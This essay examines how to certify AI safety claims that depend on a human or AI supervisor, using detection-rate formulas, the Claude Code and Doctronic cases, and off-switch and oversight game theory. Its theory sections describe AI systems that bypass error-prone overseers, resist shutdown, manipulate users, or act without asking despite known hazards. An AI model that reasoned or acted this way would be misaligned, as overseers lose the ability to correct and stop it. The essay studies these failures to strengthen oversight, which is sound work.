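# Certifying AI safety properties that hold only relative to a particular supervisor

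## What it means for a safety guarantee to depend on the supervisor

Many AI systems work under a supervisor, which can be a person, a team or a second AI model. The supervisor watches what the system does and can correct or stop it. Developers often rely on that supervisor when they claim that a system is safe. Such a claim is a *supervisor-relative guarantee*, meaning that it holds for some supervisors and fails for others even if the AI system stays the same. The *certifier* is whoever judges the claim, whether an internal assessor, an outside auditor or a regulator.

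Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions) takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. One supervisor stops 90% of the harmful actions, so 5 get through. Another stops 40%, so 30 get through. If the certifier allows at most 10 harmful actions to get through per 10,000 taken, the agent passes under the first supervisor and fails under the second. Testing the agent alone could not have revealed this difference.

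The gap between two supervisors can be wide in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the coding agent Claude Code in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands and an automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands. Anthropic makes the automated reviewer, and the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

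### Residual harm

A detection rate alone does not settle which supervisor is better, because supervisors also stop things that they should have let through. The harm that remains after supervision has two parts:

*R* = *H* × (1 − *d*) × *m* + *C* × *f* × *w*

- *R* is the residual harm, in whatever unit the certifier chooses (money, injuries, days of lost treatment).
- *H* is the number of harmful actions that the AI system attempts.
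- *d* is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the supervisor notices and stops.
- *m* is the average harm from each harmful action that the supervisor misses.
- *C* is the number of correct actions.
- *f* is the false-override rate, the share of correct actions that the supervisor wrongly stops or changes.
- *w* is the average harm from each of those wrong interventions.

In the example, *H* is 50 and *C* is 9,950. Suppose a missed harmful action counts as 100 units of harm and a wrongly stopped correct action counts as 1. If the stricter supervisor wrongly stops 1% of correct actions, residual harm is 500 + 99.5, or about 600 units. If the laxer supervisor wrongly stops 0.1%, the total is 3,000 + 10, or about 3,010. The stricter supervisor would have to stop roughly a quarter of correct actions before it became the worse choice. That margin depends heavily on *w*. If each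 wrongly stopped action counts as 5 units, the break-even point drops to about 5%.

*H* and *C* depend on the AI system and its task. The supervisor determines *d* and *f*, but their values hold only for this system and these working conditions. A supervisor who catches 90% of one system's errors may catch a far smaller share of another's. Averages can also mislead, because a supervisor who stops 45 trivial errors and misses 5 lethal ones still has a detection rate of 90%. Where harms differ much in size, a certifier should calculate the sum separately for each kind of harm and add the results.

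A pilot in Utah offers a possible example of false overrides. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used an AI system to renew existing prescriptions there, under temporary relief from state rules. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the renewal. The second doctor usually disagreed with the first one's request, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. If the second doctor was right, which nobody has established, perhaps six of every nine objections were false overrides. The harm from such delays may not be small, since Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle blames friction in getting prescriptions for about 30% of the harm that patients suffer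 from not taking their medicines.

The 91% is an agreement rate, not a detection rate. Calculating *d* would require knowing which of the AI's renewals were wrong. Doctors could produce 91% agreement whether they caught every error or almost none.

### Competence, attention and information

The detection rate depends mostly on what the supervisor can judge (competence), how steadily they look (attention) and what is available to them (information). This division follows *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which treats monitoring as picking out signs of trouble from a stream of ordinary events. On this account, the overseer must have access to the relevant signs, notice them and interpret them correctly.

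One of their cases, an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, shows what competence adds. A senior radiologist can recognise a bleed that the tool has missed, but a hospital manager cannot, even with the same scan and a whole afternoon to study it.

People can become less attentive without becoming less competent. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though they presumably knew as much about software at the end as at the start.

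The Utah doctors also show how a guarantee can depend on the supervisor's information. They judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered from the patient. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, even an expert, alert doctor may approve a drug that the patient should no longer take. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

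Ignoring lucky guesses, the detection rate for harmful actions is the product of three probabilities: that the display shows some sign of trouble, that the supervisor notices the sign, and that the supervisor then judges it correctly. Suppose these are 90%, 90% and 50%. The detection rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40%, the figure for the weaker supervisor above. Training that made the supervisor's judgment perfect would raise the rate to only 81%. To reach 90%, the deployer would also have to improve the display or the supervisor's working conditions.

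A supervisor who notices an error must also be able and willing to stop it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists power over the system and fitting intentions among the conditions of effective oversight. A nurse who spots a wrong dose adds nothing to *d* if they have no permission to halt the pump or are too afraid of a reprimand to do so. A certifier therefore has to assess the supervisor's authority and incentives as well as their skill.

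### Approving, watching and sampling

Supervisors also differ in when they review an AI's actions. Some approve each action before it takes effect, which is often called "human in the loop". This gives them the best chance of preventing harm, but it requires them to make many decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they may review permission prompts less carefully.

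Some supervisors let the system run and interrupt when something looks wrong ("human on the loop"). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users moving to this approach from approving each action. Supervisors who work this way can only stop harms that give some warning. They may stop most of a batch of faulty invoices if the agent needs an hour to send it, but if the agent deletes a database in a second, they find out afterwards.

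A reviewer who checks a 10% sample of the illustrative agent's actions after the event would see on average 5 of the 50 harmful ones and, at a 90% recognition rate, identify 4 or 5 of them. But all 50 would already have had their effect. Unless someone can undo the damage, the detection rate in the formula is therefore zero for those 10,000 actions. The reviewer can still get the system repaired or withdrawn, which lowers *H* in the next 10,000. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight.

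A single deployment can move from one kind of supervision to another. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Later phases rely on review after the fact. That change could make a true safety claim false, even if the doctors and the AI stayed the same.

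### Certificates, audits and safety cases

A *certificate* is a statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements. This definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, which reserves "declaration" for a maker's statement about its own product. Certificates are for buyers, insurers and authorities who will never see the underlying evidence.

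In an *audit*, someone gathers information about a thing and evaluates it objectively against requirements. The auditor may be an employee or an outsider, and reports to whoever ordered the work, often the company's management or a regulator. An audit may or may not lead to a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers that would cover both released products and the organisation itself, including how it makes safety decisions.

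A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer or operator usually writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor checks it for flaws. Company managers may read it too, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for self-regulation as well as government oversight. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

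Of the three, the safety case accommodates a supervisor most naturally, because its author has to argue that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", in the definition that Feakins and colleagues quote. Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI literature concentrates on tests of the finished model. They suspect that more capable systems depend more on the organisation around them, whereas they read one paper as implying that arguments from organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. For supervisor-relative claims, their complaint seems right at any level of capability, since the truth of those claims depends partly on the people supervising.

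A product certificate normally covers the product alone. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows the object of an assessment to be a product, a process, a person, an organisation or any combination of them, so a certifier could in principle certify an AI system together with its supervisors. Certifiers usually assess only the product for practical reasons. It is the same for every customer and can be examined before the first sale, whereas the people who will supervise it work for many different employers and change jobs. Certification of persons also has its own standards. As a result, a diagnostic tool can have a certificate and every radiologist in the department can have a licence, without anyone having assessed how well those radiologists catch that tool's mistakes.

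The EU's AI Act follows the same pattern. Under its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, conformity assessment concerns the requirements for a high-risk AI system, and the provider uses the CE marking to indicate that the system meets them. The Act accounts for supervisors through the system's "intended purpose", which includes the conditions of use that the provider sets out in the instructions and technical documents.

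### Claims that need a supervisor and claims that do not

Some safety claims don't depend on the supervisor. "This agent cannot send data to outsiders, because the machine it runs on has no network access" is true or false whoever is on duty, and an inspector can check the machine again after any change. But "A clinician will catch wrong doses before they reach the patient" can't be judged true or false until someone specifies the clinician, the workload and the screen. In the formula, the lack of network access removes a class of harmful actions from *H*, while the clinician affects *d*.

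*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a related distinction between "inability" arguments, that a system lacks the ability to cause harm, and "control" arguments, that it has the ability but something restrains it. This only partly matches the distinction between guarantees that depend on a supervisor and those that don't, because the restraint may be a locked door rather than a person who can get tired.

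Developers do not rely on barriers alone, mostly because barriers take effort to set up and limit what an agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration. An agent with no network access also cannot do work that needs the network.

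Real deployments involve both sorts of claim. Doctronic's system has hard stops against unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs, and these should work no matter which doctor is reviewing. But when Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician reviews every refill in the first phase. The state's finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes, is therefore evidence about the AI and its doctors together. It is little evidence of how safe the same AI would be if doctors checked one case in ten.

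### Provider and deployer

Under the AI Act, the *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, and normally employs the supervisors. According to a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, summarised by Langer and colleagues, under the Act the provider decides what oversight measures the system needs, and the deployer assigns people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out.

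This means the truth of the provider's claim depends on another organisation's staff. A provider might test its system with supervisors who catch 90% of harmful actions and report the result honestly. A hospital might then buy the system and assign supervisors with twice the workload, who catch only 40%. The provider cannot see how the hospital staffs the role, and the hospital may not know which errors the system tends to make, so it cannot tell whom to hire or what to train them for. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, judged many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems to be overly optimistic, and gave practical advice to both providers and deployers.

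Customers can also remove the supervisor. Anthropic designed Claude Code's permission prompts so that a person would check risky commands, but it found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. A safety claim that relied on the prompts would have been false for those sessions, however good the reviewers were in the others.

Doctronic is unusual because it both provides the AI and supervises it. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company is fully responsible for monitoring and reports each month how often its AI and the reviewing physicians agree. It knows who its supervisors are and can adjust the AI when they object, which an ordinary provider cannot easily do. But the physicians work for a company that hopes to expand if the pilot goes well, and their agreement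 with the AI is part of the evidence used to judge the pilot. Utah's AI office has since begun an independent review.

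## Finding out whether a guarantee depends on the supervisor

To find out whether a safety claim depends on the supervisor, a certifier can hold the AI system fixed, change one thing about the supervisor, and check whether the claim is still true. The change might be to the supervisor's training, the length of the shift or the layout of the screen. If the claim stays true under every change that could plausibly occur in use, the certifier can treat it as a claim about the AI system alone. If some change makes it false, the claim is supervisor-relative, and the certifier should record where it fails.

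The agent in the earlier example attempts 50 harmful actions in every 10,000, and the claim is that at most 10 get through. If the display shows a sign of trouble in 98% of harmful cases, the supervisor notices 97% of those signs, and the supervisor judges 95% of the noticed ones correctly, the detection rate is about 90% and about 5 harmful actions get through. If the other two rates stay fixed, the claim holds as long as the supervisor notices at least about 86% of the signs.

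An easy first test is to assume a supervisor who approves everything. If the claim still holds, it doesn't depend on the supervisor catching problems. The certifier should also try a supervisor who stops far too much, since false overrides can cause harm too.

Changing one variable at a time can miss failures that appear only when several change together. In the example, the claim still holds if the display shows only 90% of the signs, when 8 or 9 harmful actions get through, or if the supervisor notices only 90% of the signs, when about 8 do. If both happen, 11 or 12 get through and the claim is false. Poor displays and tired supervisors may well occur in the same workplace, so a certifier should also test the combinations that seem likely.

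Holding the AI fixed means using the same model, settings, tools and tasks, but the AI's behaviour may still change with the supervisor. Some systems decide for themselves when to ask for approval, and they might ask less often if they expect the supervisor to decide badly. The number of harmful actions the AI attempts (*H*) would then also depend on the supervisor. Theoretical work on AI systems that defer to people shows how this can happen. Each of its theorems, which are often cited as reasons to expect deference, depends on assumptions about the human.

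### Competence: the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

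The human knows what the action is worth, *U*. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of that worth, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational human, who allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human blocks it only if it is bad.

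Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting for a rational human is worth 7, because the human blocks the bad cases. Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever case it is. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 7 − 10*e*

This exceeds 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. A robot facing a human with a 40% error rate will bypass them because it is trying to help them.

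When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, and the robot's proposal is more likely to be good than bad, the robot does better by waiting for the human only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the proposal is bad. If a better robot makes proposals that are good 95% of the time, the human's error rate has to be below 5%. A supervisor who is reliable enough for one version of a system to wait for might therefore not be reliable enough for the next, even if the supervisor's error rate hasn't changed.

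The robot acts on its own estimate of *e*, which may be wrong. If the human errs 10% of the time but the robot's estimate is 35%, the robot acts at once and gets 4, when it would have got 6 by waiting. So the certifier needs to know both how competent the supervisors are and how competent the AI estimates them to be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have an off switch. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child one. In their main model of an imperfect human, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. A certifier could check this convenient assumption by comparing supervisors' error rates on trivial and serious cases.

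Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the need for that assumption. Their analysis works for any pattern of human error and any beliefs on the robot's part. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average worth when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. The human's two probabilities correspond to the false-override rate *f* and the detection rate *d*, measured on the actions that the AI refers to the human. In the example, waiting is worth

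7 × (1 − *f*) − 3 × (1 − *d*)

With a strict supervisor (*d* at 90%, *f* at 40%), waiting is worth 3.9, which is less than acting at once, so the robot acts without showing them the proposal. With a lax one (*d* at 40%, *f* at 5%), waiting is worth 4.85, so the robot waits. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, the robot waits for the strict supervisor but switches itself off if it has the lax one. A certifier therefore cannot predict from the detection rate alone whether the robot will defer.

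### When the AI has the wrong model of the human

All of this assumes that the robot has sound beliefs about what the human values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that a shutdown button matters most when something has gone wrong, and that those beliefs may be what has gone wrong. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's formula for what the human values. In half of those cases, the error does serious damage. Under the faulty formula, carrying on looks best whatever the human's preferences are, so the robot has no reason to obey an order to shut down, and the human loses 50 when it carries on.

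These cases make up 5% of the total and contribute −2.5 to the average result. The human can gain at most 2 in any other case, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. A certifier who varied the supervisor would find that the claim "this system is beneficial on average" is false for all of them, so the claim is not supervisor-relative.

Carey then considered an AI with a hard-coded response to the shutdown order. The human can ask for a modest but safe option and order a shutdown if the AI does something else, which yields an average of 0.9. A human who gives poor orders still does badly, so the claim has become supervisor-relative. This fix still fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, and that the AI has no incentive to remove.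 The certifier would then have to trust one simple component rather than the AI's whole picture of human values.

The robot's uncertainty also has to last until the human decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent which treats its goal as settled generally gains from weakening the human's power to override it. Clark accepts that there is disagreement about how many real systems are like that.

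### Attention: shutdown instructability

In the off-switch game the human always considers the robot's proposal. Real supervisors may not be looking. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made attention an explicit condition. Their running example is a chatbot that its developer has trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after the user has asked it to stop. They define three properties, in which *U* is the outcome's value to the human and 0 is a neutral outcome:

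- *Obedience*: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The AI shuts down whenever the human requests it. The "do" means that this must hold even if someone imposes the request from outside, in a situation where this human would not have made it.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, the expected value of letting the AI continue is lower than that of shutting it down. Unnecessary requests do not count against vigilance.
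- *Caution*: E[*U* if the AI shuts down] ≥ 0. This prevents the AI from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

An AI's policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant with probability 1. Carey and Everitt prove that any such policy has an expected value for the human of at least 0. If the human observes a situation where shutdown is better, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient AI complies. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The policy is therefore at least as good on average as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected value of at least 0.

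Suppose letting an AI continue is worth +5 in 80% of situations and −100 in the other 20%, the dangerous ones, and that shutting it down is worth 0. A human who shuts it down in all the dangerous situations and no others gets 4 on average. If the human misses a share *m* of the dangerous situations, the average is 4 − 20*m*, which is negative once they miss more than 20%. If continuing in a dangerous situation is worth −1,000 instead, the average is negative once they miss more than 2%.

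A certifier can therefore accept some lapses in vigilance if the possible harm has a known limit, but none if it doesn't. Carey and Everitt show that for any policy that fails to ensure vigilance, there is some set of human preferences, with matching behaviour, under which the human would have been better off shutting the AI down. The loss can be arbitrarily large.

"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" says that an agent is shutdown instructable only "relative to a particular human and interaction". The interaction matters because the AI can affect the human's vigilance. A user who is generally alert might still fail to notice that a chatbot is manipulating them, so a certifier has to measure the supervisor's attention while they are working with the actual system.

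A person who knows nothing about the AI can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown. Better information lets them stay vigilant with fewer requests, so a vigilance score means little without the false-override rate. Vigilance is also hard to measure directly because its definition refers to what the human truly values. In practice, a certifier would have to decide in advance which situations count as dangerous and then check whether supervisors intervene in them.

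Obedience alone is a poor substitute for the whole set of conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a different proof that an AI can be *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, and also shows that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent in general. A provider can therefore show that its system always stops on command without showing that people are better off with it.

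### Information: when a rational human is not enough

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI may avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

In one of their examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only the human knows. The assistant has code for the job, which is either legacy code (made for 1.0) or modern code (made for 2.0), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

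| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so a rational human refuses and gets 0. It is worth +2 on average on version 2.0, so the human agrees. The average over both versions is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code is then worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth 0 on version 1.0, because the human refuses to run it, and +5 on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75. The best strategy therefore takes some decisions away from a human who makes no mistakes, because only the assistant knows the type of code.

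Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always defers. In the example, the human would then allow legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of 2.

Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the AI one extra message to choose from changes its best strategy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Giving the human better information can also make the AI wait less often. In a variant of the file example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit, but runs one type of code without asking if the human can see the full version number.

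The average payoff in that variant rises from 1 to 4/3, so the human is better off even though the AI defers less. More generally, extra information or communication never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve together, assuming they coordinate perfectly. If the human ignores what the AI's decision to wait reveals, giving the human more information can lower the payoff. A certifier should therefore not assume that a better dashboard keeps an existing claim true. The same dashboard may make one of the claims "the AI always waits for approval" and "the outcome is good on average" true and the other false, so each needs its own test.

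### When the AI decides whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to "play" (act on its own) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct or stop the AI only if the AI asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

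Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human does not lose. The theorem requires two structural assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, in which each side's long-run value is the sum of a shared part and a part that its own choices cannot affect. The second, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. This assumption might fail for a trainee who learns from each request or an expert whose skills fade without practice.

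The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the AI and the human identical rewards, though the theorem then becomes almost trivial. Overman and Bayati also prove a stronger result for a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If some combination of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, one such combination does so with the least oversight, and neither side can reduce the oversight further on its own without giving up safety. This condition assumes that when the AI proposes an unsafe action, the supervisor can replace it with a safe one or stop the system.

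The guarantee weakens quickly if the human's and the AI's rewards differ even slightly. If each reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human can lose as much as 4κ / (1 − γ) when the AI stops asking. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 40 units. For comparison, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50 in one of Overman and Bayati's simulations.

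Two language models, one playing the AI and the other its human supervisor, were also trained on simulated office and household tasks. The AI learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and only 3.9% of safe ones. This is encouraging evidence that a system can learn when to ask, but not evidence about human supervisors, because a language model played the human and the simulation ensured a safe next step whenever the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw it.

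*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private information. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The floor operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to the operator and a hazardous one −840, so the operator values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve it if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even though its sensors show that the grasp is dangerous.

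If the operator instead knows that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, a request leads to a shutdown, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. Only the operator's interpretation of a request has changed, while the robot and the operator's eyesight, training and priorities are the same. An operator could also learn this robot's risks over repeated rounds, but in Tong's example that means waiting for a stack to topple or a load to drop.

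### Turning premises into test items

If a provider cites results like these to support a claim that its system defers to people, the certifier can list what each result assumes about the human and check those assumptions against the people who will supervise the system.

| Premise about the supervisor | Where it matters | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Makes few enough errors to be worth waiting for | Off-switch game | Both kinds of error on the actions that the AI refers, separately for trivial and serious cases |
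| Requests shutdown whenever the visible evidence calls for it | Shutdown instructability | The share of dangerous situations in which supervisors intervene, late in a shift as well as early |
| Understands what a request from the AI implies | Garber and colleagues; Tong | Whether supervisors look harder, or refuse more often, when a request signals danger |
| Can make or order a safe correction | Oversight Game | What happens after supervisors intervene |
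| Gains nothing from extra requests | Oversight Game | Whether supervisors' skills fade when the AI rarely asks |

The theorems concern idealised agents that choose the best strategy exactly, so confirming every row would not show how a real AI behaves. A language model that learned in training to ask for approval may ignore the supervisor's competence or weigh it badly. The certifier can test this by giving the AI the same tasks under a supervisor who judges well, one who approves everything and one who refuses at random. If the AI asks less often or attempts more harmful actions under one of them, the certifier cannot apply a value of *H* measured with one supervisor to another.

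## Writing the supervisor into the safety case

Before describing the supervisor, the author of a safety case should ask whether a different design would make the supervisor unnecessary. Makers of medical devices already have to think in this order. ISO (2019) devotes clause 7.1 of ISO 14971, its risk-management standard for these devices, to choosing between risk controls. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body, gives the order of preference:

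1. *Safe design.* The manufacturer removes the hazard, for example by designing a single-use device so that nobody can reuse it.
2. *Protective measures.* A cover, barrier or alarm makes harm less likely or less severe.
3. *Information and training.* Warnings, instructions and courses tell users what to do and what to avoid.

Manufacturers move down the list only when the option above is impossible or leaves too much risk. They must verify that each measure works and creates no new risks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and the benefits don't outweigh it, they must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends a similar order for safety-critical AI: first limit where, when and how people use it, then add a human in the loop.

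Reliance on people comes last because it is the least certain. A cover over a live part protects everyone who touches the device, while a warning protects only those who read it, remember it and act on it. Alarms are a borderline case because BSI lists them as protective measures, but an alarm that calls for human action prevents harm only if somebody responds. The same is true of an AI agent that flags its risky actions for approval, so a certifier shouldn't count the flag as a safeguard separate from the person who reads it.

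The agent in the earlier example attempts 50 harmful actions in every 10,000, and the claim that at most 10 get through requires the supervisor to stop 80% of them. Suppose 35 of the 50 involve sending data to outsiders. Cutting off the agent's network access leaves 15, and the supervisor then needs to stop only a third of those. If further barriers removed another 5, the claim would hold even if the supervisor approved everything.

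The gain may be smaller in practice, because the remaining harms are probably harder to spot. Programmed limits work where engineers can say in advance what the system must never do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise but are understood well enough for engineers to control with fixed rules. Nobody can write such complete rules for an agent with open-ended tasks, so its supervisor has to catch the harms that couldn't be defined in advance.

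### Making "a human reviews all outputs" testable

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system made its classification. A safety case could truthfully have included the claim that a human reviewed those outputs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends judging oversight by its practical effect. According to the paper, reviewers need evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, and both the permission and the ability to change what happens. A *supervisor specification* states these needs as written conditions on the supervisors, and the certifier certifies the claim under those conditions.

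Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. The agent works in a sandbox with one opening: it can propose changes to the live customer database, and each of these needs a supervisor's approval. In a month of 20 working days, the agent takes 10,000 actions and proposes 1,000 such changes. Fifteen of them would be harmful: 6 destroy records, 5 give people access to data they should not see, and 4 charge customers the wrong amount. The specification might read as follows (all the figures are invented):

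| Condition | Specification |
|---|---|
| Who | An engineer with at least two years' experience of this billing system, who did not set the agent's task |
| Training | A one-day course on this agent's typical errors, with a practical test at the end |
| What they see | The exact command, the number of records it affects, a preview of the values before and after, and the original request; the agent's own summary appears last |
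| Workload | At most 25 changes a day, with at least five minutes for each |
| Power to stop | Can reject any change or pause the agent without asking a manager; rejections do not count against delivery targets |
| If nobody is available | The change does not run |
| Detection rate | At least 95% for destroyed records, 90% for wrong access and 60% for wrong charges |
| False-override rate | At most 5% of correct changes |

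The workload limit determines how many supervisors the company must pay. The agent proposes 50 changes a day, so the company needs two supervisors on duty, each reviewing for about two hours. If the agent proposes twice as many changes, the company needs four. Deployers should find out whether they can afford this before they buy the system.

At these rates, supervisors miss an average of 2.4 harmful changes: 0.3 that destroy records, 0.5 that give wrong access and 1.6 that set wrong charges. The provider can then claim: *with supervisors who meet this specification, version 3 of the agent makes on average at most 3 harmful changes to the live database per 10,000 actions*. The safety case has to support each part of that claim.

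| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes at most 15 harmful changes per 10,000 actions, in the stated mix | Engineers with unlimited time check the logs of a long trial | The company's tasks resemble the trial, and the agent behaves the same with other supervisors |
| Every change to the live database goes to a supervisor | Inspectors examine the permissions and try to get round them | Nobody later switches on a mode that skips approval |
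| The display shows enough to recognise each kind of error | Experts identify the errors from the display alone | The preview is accurate |
| Supervisors reach the stated rates | Seeded tests, which place known errors in the supervisors' ordinary work | Real errors are no harder to spot than the seeded ones |
| A rejected change does not happen | Testers reject changes and watch what the agent does next | The agent does not achieve the same result in several smaller steps |
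| The company keeps to the specification | Rosters, training records and review times | The records are accurate |

The table shows how a claim can fail while the supervisors do everything right. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. Here, coverage is the share of harmful changes that reach a supervisor, detection is the share of those that the supervisor recognises, and remediation is the share of recognised changes that somebody stops. The supervisors in the example recognise 84% overall. If 5% of changes bypass them and 2% of the rejected ones run anyway, the product is 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.98, or about 78%. About 3.3 harmful changes then get through, and the claim is false. Bypasses are a realistic worry, as the Claude Code sessions that skip permission prompts show.

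This kind of argument has a precedent in the testing of self-driving cars with a safety driver on board. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) proposed a safety case with three parts: the supervisor is alert and responds in time, the supervisor manages failures adequately, and the car's failures are of a kind that people can supervise effectively. The third part is easy to forget because it concerns the machine. It is why the first sub-claim above fixes the mix of errors as well as their number. If a new version of the agent proposed 15 harmful changes that were all wrong charges, it would be no more error-prone than before, but supervisors who caught 60% of them would let 6 through.

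### Layers of oversight

The billing supervisors miss 40% of wrong charges, but an accountant who checks invoices every month could find many of these and refund the customers. A complete safety case therefore has to describe more than the person who approves the changes. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight: *real-time* oversight of single outputs, *systemic* oversight of patterns across many cases, and *compliance* oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

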